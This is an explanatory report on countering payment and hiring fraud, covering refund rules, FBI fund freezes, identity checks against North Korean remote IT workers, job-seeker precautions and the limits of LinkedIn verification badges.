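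In June 2026, the UK was still the only country that required refunds for authorised payment fraud, according to Seers (2026). Singapore's rules, in force since December 2024, cover phishing in which criminals use stolen login details, but not transfers that victims made themselves. The bank pays if it failed to meet specified duties, such as a 12-hour pause on risky actions after someone activates a new security token. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block scam texts as required, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework also links compensation to a company's failure to meet its duties.

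Britain leaves phone companies and online platforms out of its refund rule, and banks want them to pay a share of the refunds. UK Finance reports that 66% of authorised payment frauds begin online, though these are mostly small purchase scams and account for 32% of the money lost. The regulator planned to consult formally on changes to the rule in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

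### Getting the money back

When the controls fail, recovery depends on finding the money before it moves again. In the United States, a victim's complaint can reach the FBI's recovery team, which sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. If the money has already gone to a second account, the team can pursue it there. The team froze $679 million in 2025, including $172 million from 326 international cases, so money that has left the country can sometimes be recovered.

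The $679 million was 58% of the money at stake in the cases the FBI's team took, but about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year. British firms recovered 16% of the value of claims that qualified for a refund. The British figure covers ordinary consumer claims, including slow scams that victims report long after the money has moved, while the FBI's team takes cases where a freeze still looks possible.

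Speed matters because a bank can freeze only what is still in the account. The Missouri home buyer's $1.3 million went to the account of another victim, whom another fraudster had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In August 2025, another group of buyers wired more than $449,000 to a criminal posing as their lawyers. Their real lawyers made no progress with the receiving bank, but the full amount was still there when the FBI's team asked for a freeze. If the clerk in the Friday attempt had paid and not learned the truth until Monday, the gang would have had the whole weekend to move the money. The FBI advises victims to ask their bank for a recall at once, then file a complaint with the full transaction details, whatever the amount.

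Cryptocurrency is harder to recover because no bank stands between sender and recipient, and nobody can reverse a completed transfer. An exchange can freeze coins still in an account it manages, and the issuers of some currencies can block particular coins. Otherwise, once coins reach a wallet that only the thief controls, investigators can often see them but can't take them back without the thief's keys. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, or 54%, of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. For many of those victims, the last payment a bank could have stopped was the transfer to an exchange. A payee-name check may not help with that transfer, because the exchange account can be in the victim's own name.

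## Identity checks in hiring

A clerk can check a payment request by calling the finance director on a number the company already has, but the company has no such record for a job applicant. It has to identify the applicant mostly from what that person supplies, and a fake applicant supplies the CV, references, documents and delivery address.

An employer can catch a false identity at six points between the application and the first payday.

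| Stage | Check | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Compare details across applicants and find former employers' numbers independently | Amazon says it stopped over 1,800 suspected North Korean operatives; KnowBe4 checked references only by email and hired an impostor |
| Interview | Live video, unexpected questions, comparison between calls | Four interviews missed KnowBe4's impostor; Pindrop says its recruiter noticed one |
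| Documents | Inspect the document and match it to a live face | A fake start-up's researchers found AI traces in one licence; another was a genuine photograph of a stranger's |
| Laptop delivery | Hand over the laptop only to someone with matching photo ID | KnowBe4 adopted this after its mistake |
| First sign-in | Limit access and look for remote control or malicious software | Caught impostors at KnowBe4 and Amazon |
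| Payroll | Pay only into an account in the employee's name | Governments recommend watching for mismatches but name no case |

### From application to first payday

Employers can start with the cheapest checks. *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* (Lundin, 2026) reports that Amazon looks for small errors such as wrongly formatted phone numbers and inconsistent education histories. Amazon's total of 1,800 counts suspected fake candidates, so it may include honest applicants with untidy records.

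Job platforms can see patterns that a single employer can't. In an IC3 alert published on 31 July, eleven governments list several, including the same identity document used for many accounts and frequent changes of bank details. They urge platforms to review documents strictly, require in-person interviews and set up automatic alerts for suspicious entries. They also tell employers to look for unnatural phrasing in profiles, but concede that language models can now write convincing profiles.

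*The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* (Chukwu, 2026) recommends asking interview candidates to turn their head or hold up an object while answering an unexpected question. This may disrupt a face swap, but it would not have exposed KnowBe4's impostor, who showed his own face.

Comparing calls may work better. Pindrop says its suspicious candidate, "Ivan X", reapplied under the same name through another recruiter eight days later and looked like a different person on the second call. Any employer can make this comparison without buying software.

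In the best-documented cases, employers caught the impostor after hiring. At KnowBe4, malicious software set off an alarm, and the security team cut off the new engineer's computer after he had been online for 25 minutes. He had not yet taken any data. An impostor who quietly did the job would not have set off that alarm. Amazon caught a quieter impostor in 2025 after its monitoring flagged a laptop in Arizona whose keystrokes took slightly longer than normal to reach Seattle. The delay suggested that someone overseas was controlling the laptop.

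No single signal of this kind is reliable. Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* warns that many honest employees use a VPN, a service that can hide a user's location. It also found that less than half of three suspected workers' activity fell within expected business hours. The activity peaked at 9 a.m. North Korean time, but that is also working time in China and Australia.

Employers can also catch impostors at payroll, since these workers often avoid direct deposit or give a third party's account. Requiring an account in the employee's name would stop some of them, although a helper may be able to open one in the stolen name.

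### Why a stolen identity passes

A background check uses a name, date of birth and Social Security number to find out whether the person they belong to has a criminal record or really held a certain job. If the identity belongs to a real American with a clean history, the results are accurate and reassuring, but they don't show that the applicant is that person. KnowBe4's later review did find inconsistent names in its impostor's paperwork, so a more careful reading might have raised doubts.

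A selfie check is meant to show that an identity document belongs to the applicant. The applicant photographs the document and films their own face, and software compares the two. This can fail if the fraudster has put their own photograph into the document, as Microsoft found North Korean workers doing. It can also fail if the document's real owner takes the selfie for a fee, or if software replaces the camera feed with a fake video.

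Reading a passport's chip exposes an altered photograph, because the chip holds a copy of the original picture, digitally signed by the issuing government. Someone paid to present their own genuine passport would still pass.

### Meeting in person

Software can't take a person's place at an in-person interview. A worker in China can do several video interviews in a day, but for each interview in Ohio the group has to find someone who can attend, pay them and trust them not to talk. Lundin reports that some large employers, including Google, have brought back in-person interview rounds even for remote jobs.

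A trusted local agent, such as a colleague in another office, can provide much of the same protection without a flight. KnowBe4 now sends laptops to a pickup point near the new employee's address, where staff check photo ID. Lundin thinks this step alone would have prevented the KnowBe4 incident, which is plausible, though a helper could have shown the staff a forged licence. Using a pickup point is probably still safer than shipping to the address on the worker's identity document, which the FBI recommended in July 2025, because a forged document can carry the helper's address.

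According to the eleven governments, stand-ins now meet employers face to face, so meeting candidates in person does not fully prevent impersonation. A meeting shows that a real person matches a document on that day, but somebody else may do the work. An employer can make this harder by holding part of the technical interview in person and comparing the candidate with the person on later video calls, because the stand-in would then have to be a competent programmer and keep appearing on the calls.

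### Evidence and judgment

Nobody seems to have run trials of hiring checks like those of phishing training. The best-supported finding is that ordinary video interviews and background checks can miss a stolen identity, since the convicted helpers' schemes got workers into hundreds of companies. Two cases also provide good evidence that monitoring the first sign-in can catch impostors. Advice about in-person meetings, laptop pickup and unexpected questions is based on judgment. The July alert includes no figures on how well its controls work.

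There is some indirect evidence that existing checks have an effect. The FBI says the workers are paying a growing number of Americans to help them, partly because companies have become better at detecting them. If so, the checks are costing the workers money.

The FBI calls its approach "identity in depth", meaning several layers of checks throughout a person's employment. Unit 42, the consulting arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also recommends layers and says no single control is enough, according to Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026). But the layers can fail together, because an American who rents out their own identity can pass the background check, selfie, laptop pickup and payroll check. A fifth check of the same kind would achieve little. Monitoring the laptop is different because it tests who is using it.

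When fake applicants are rare, most alarms will be false, as with cloned calls. If 20 of 2,000 applicants are fake, a check that flags 80% of the fakes and 5% of the honest applicants will flag 16 fakes and 99 honest people. An employer should therefore give flagged applicants a second check instead of rejecting them.

### Costs, rights and the law

American law limits which documents employers can ask for. Employers complete Form I-9 for every new employee to confirm the right to work, and the employee chooses which of the accepted documents to show. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide, warns employers that demanding particular documents, or more than the rules require, can count as unlawful discrimination. The FBI's October notice, however, suggests that requiring a US passport or several forms of identification would make things harder for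 fraudulent workers. Requiring a US passport would shut out many Americans who don't have one and immigrants who have the right to work.

An employer can reduce the legal risk by keeping its security check separate from Form I-9, accepting a range of documents and treating everyone in similar jobs alike. Federal law also bars decisions based on race or national origin, so an accent or a Korean surname is not a legitimate reason for extra checks. It is not a useful one either, since the fake applicants use other people's names. The FBI similarly notes that lists of suspicious names can block the real people whose identities the fake applicants stole.

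Employers also have a strong reason to check identities, because the United States can penalise a company under its sanctions for paying a North Korean worker, even unknowingly.

Some checks are harder for honest applicants than for fraudsters. A disabled applicant may be unable to turn their head on request, and a deaf applicant reading live captions may look away from the camera and answer late, as someone reading a translation would. Chukwu recommends treating such signs as reasons to look further, with a person reviewing any automated result. Employers should also offer another way to complete the check.

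Collecting face scans and copies of passports also creates a privacy risk, because changing a password won't stop someone who has stolen them. State laws on biometric data may apply too. Chukwu advises employers to collect only what they need and avoid GPS tracking, and suggests using the sign-in records they already keep. Welling and colleagues list geolocation tracking as a possible control, but an employer can usually confirm a laptop's approximate location without tracking its user's movements.

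Meeting finalists in person takes time and money, and TechRadar's *FBI claims North Korean workers are hacking the US companies* notes that it isn't always possible. Matthew Knoot's scheme cost the four employers an average of at least $125,000 each in checks and repairs. If flying in a finalist costs $1,000, the meetings would pay for themselves if they stopped one such impostor in every 125 finalists. Most employers probably face a much lower rate, so it makes sense to reserve the meetings for remote jobs with access to source code, money or sensitive data. Employers that pay for the trip avoid excluding people who can't afford it.

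### What a job seeker can check

A job seeker can apply the callback principle by finding the employer's website independently and calling the number there. The Wall Street Journal reported that Jorge Robles answered written programming questions for a company called Antech Systems and learned by email that he had the job. He had never spoken to anyone, so he called Antech, which told him the offer was a hoax.

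Scammers can pose as recruiters for real jobs, so finding the job on the company's careers page doesn't show that the recruiter is genuine. Entrepreneur's *He Was Laid Off, Posted on LinkedIn* (2026) describes how Nick Russell, after posting about losing his job at Epic Games, received an email from a fake recruiter about a real senior role at Blizzard, another games company. It is safer to apply through the company's site, or to ask the company whether the recruiter works there and sent the message.

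The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Fraudulent Job Offers & Email Scams* (2026) gives two rules: never pay to get a job, and never deposit a cheque and pass the money on. The first rule also applies to a worker who has to pay a deposit to withdraw "earnings", whatever the dashboard shows. Like payment controls, these rules work however genuine the message looks.

Programmers should also refuse to run unknown code on a computer that holds anything valuable. Chukwu describes a fake recruitment process, discovered after an attack in July 2026, in which the candidate opened a digitally signed installer. Within about an hour, the attackers had stolen cryptocurrency and login details. Candidates who have confirmed that the employer is real can ask to do a coding exercise in an online editor or on the employer's own machine.

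The resource centre tells applicants to send no identity documents or bank details until they have verified the employer and the offer, but security advisers want employers to check identity before the interview. Employers could resolve this conflict by asking finalists to show a document in person or on a live call, and requesting copies only after an offer. Americans who fear that a fake applicant might use their identity can place a "Self-Lock" on their record in E-Verify, the government's system for confirming the right to work, as the FBI suggested in May 2024, but the lock works only if the employer uses E-Verify.

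### What a LinkedIn badge proves

LinkedIn offers separate identity and workplace checks. To get an identity badge, members show government ID to an outside company, and in many countries they need a passport with a chip, according to ContentIn's *What Is the LinkedIn Verification Badge?*. A workplace badge confirms a link to an employer. Neither badge proves that a job offer is genuine or that the person who passed the check still controls the account.

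Since September 2025, LinkedIn members who add a title such as "Recruiter" have had to verify their workplace. The rule also covers senior titles such as vice president (Help Net Security, *LinkedIn expands company verification, mandates workplace checks for certain roles*). It did not immediately cover existing recruiters, and LinkedIn expected some fraudsters to choose titles that weren't on its list (Storyboard18, *LinkedIn tightens verification rules for recruiters and executives amid hiring scams*, 2025).

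Fraudsters can take over a verified account instead of creating one. Jay Jones, who hunts for fake recruiters, found fraudsters using several stolen accounts to pose as staff of Argenta, a recruiting firm in Colorado, according to TechSpot's *This guy has spent two years hunting fake job listings on LinkedIn* (2026). One account belonged to a dentist in Chile. LinkedIn accepted the reports but allowed 14 days for corrections or an appeal. The delay protects honest members from malicious reports, but it also gave the fraudsters two more weeks with a verification badge and an employer's name.

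In *I've gotten thousands of fake LinkedIn profiles removed*, Jones complains that the site's signs of trust are easy to imitate and that enforcement is slow. He says he has flagged about 7,000 profiles, but that total doesn't show how many had verification badges or how common fraud is among verified accounts. LinkedIn, which reports more than 115 million verified members, could settle the question by publishing fraud rates for verified and unverified recruiters. Until it does, job seekers have no good measure of how much safer a badge makes them.

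LinkedIn added more checks in September 2026. It is testing a feature that lets colleagues confirm each other's work history, and it will let companies remove people who falsely list themselves as employees (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn expands verifications*). Those who vouch must have a verified profile, a connection at least a year old and two-factor sign-in (Сизов, 2026, *LinkedIn додає нові інструменти для боротьби з фальшивими профілями*). These requirements should stop new accounts from vouching for one another, but they will do less to stop North Korean workers who rent real people's long-established accounts.

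Verification also carries privacy risks for members. In February 2026, researchers found source code belonging to Persona, one of LinkedIn's ID-checking partners, on an open government server, according to TechSpective (2026). Although they found source code rather than members' passports, the lapse is a fair reason to hesitate before submitting ID.

Job seekers who refuse to verify their identity on LinkedIn may now get fewer interviews. Recruiters can choose to see only verified applicants, according to The Job Insiders' *Do You Need to Have a Verified Profile on LinkedIn?* (2026). LinkedIn has more than a billion members, and roughly nine in ten have no verification badge. A recruiter who uses the filter will miss honest people without the right passport or a work email address, while a fraudster who rents a verified account can still appear in the results.

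### Who has to prove what

An employer can require a passport, a selfie and an office visit, but an applicant who asks a recruiter for the same proof may lose the job. That risk is harder to take after months of searching. Fake recruiters take advantage of this, and of the fact that people expect to answer personal questions when they apply for work.

Employers could cheaply reduce the imbalance by publishing a phone number or web page where applicants can confirm a recruiter's name and a job offer, and they should do so before asking for any documents. Robles could check his offer because someone at Antech answered the phone. Only four people contacted Antech about the fake job, so the calls can't have taken much time, though a famous employer would receive many more.
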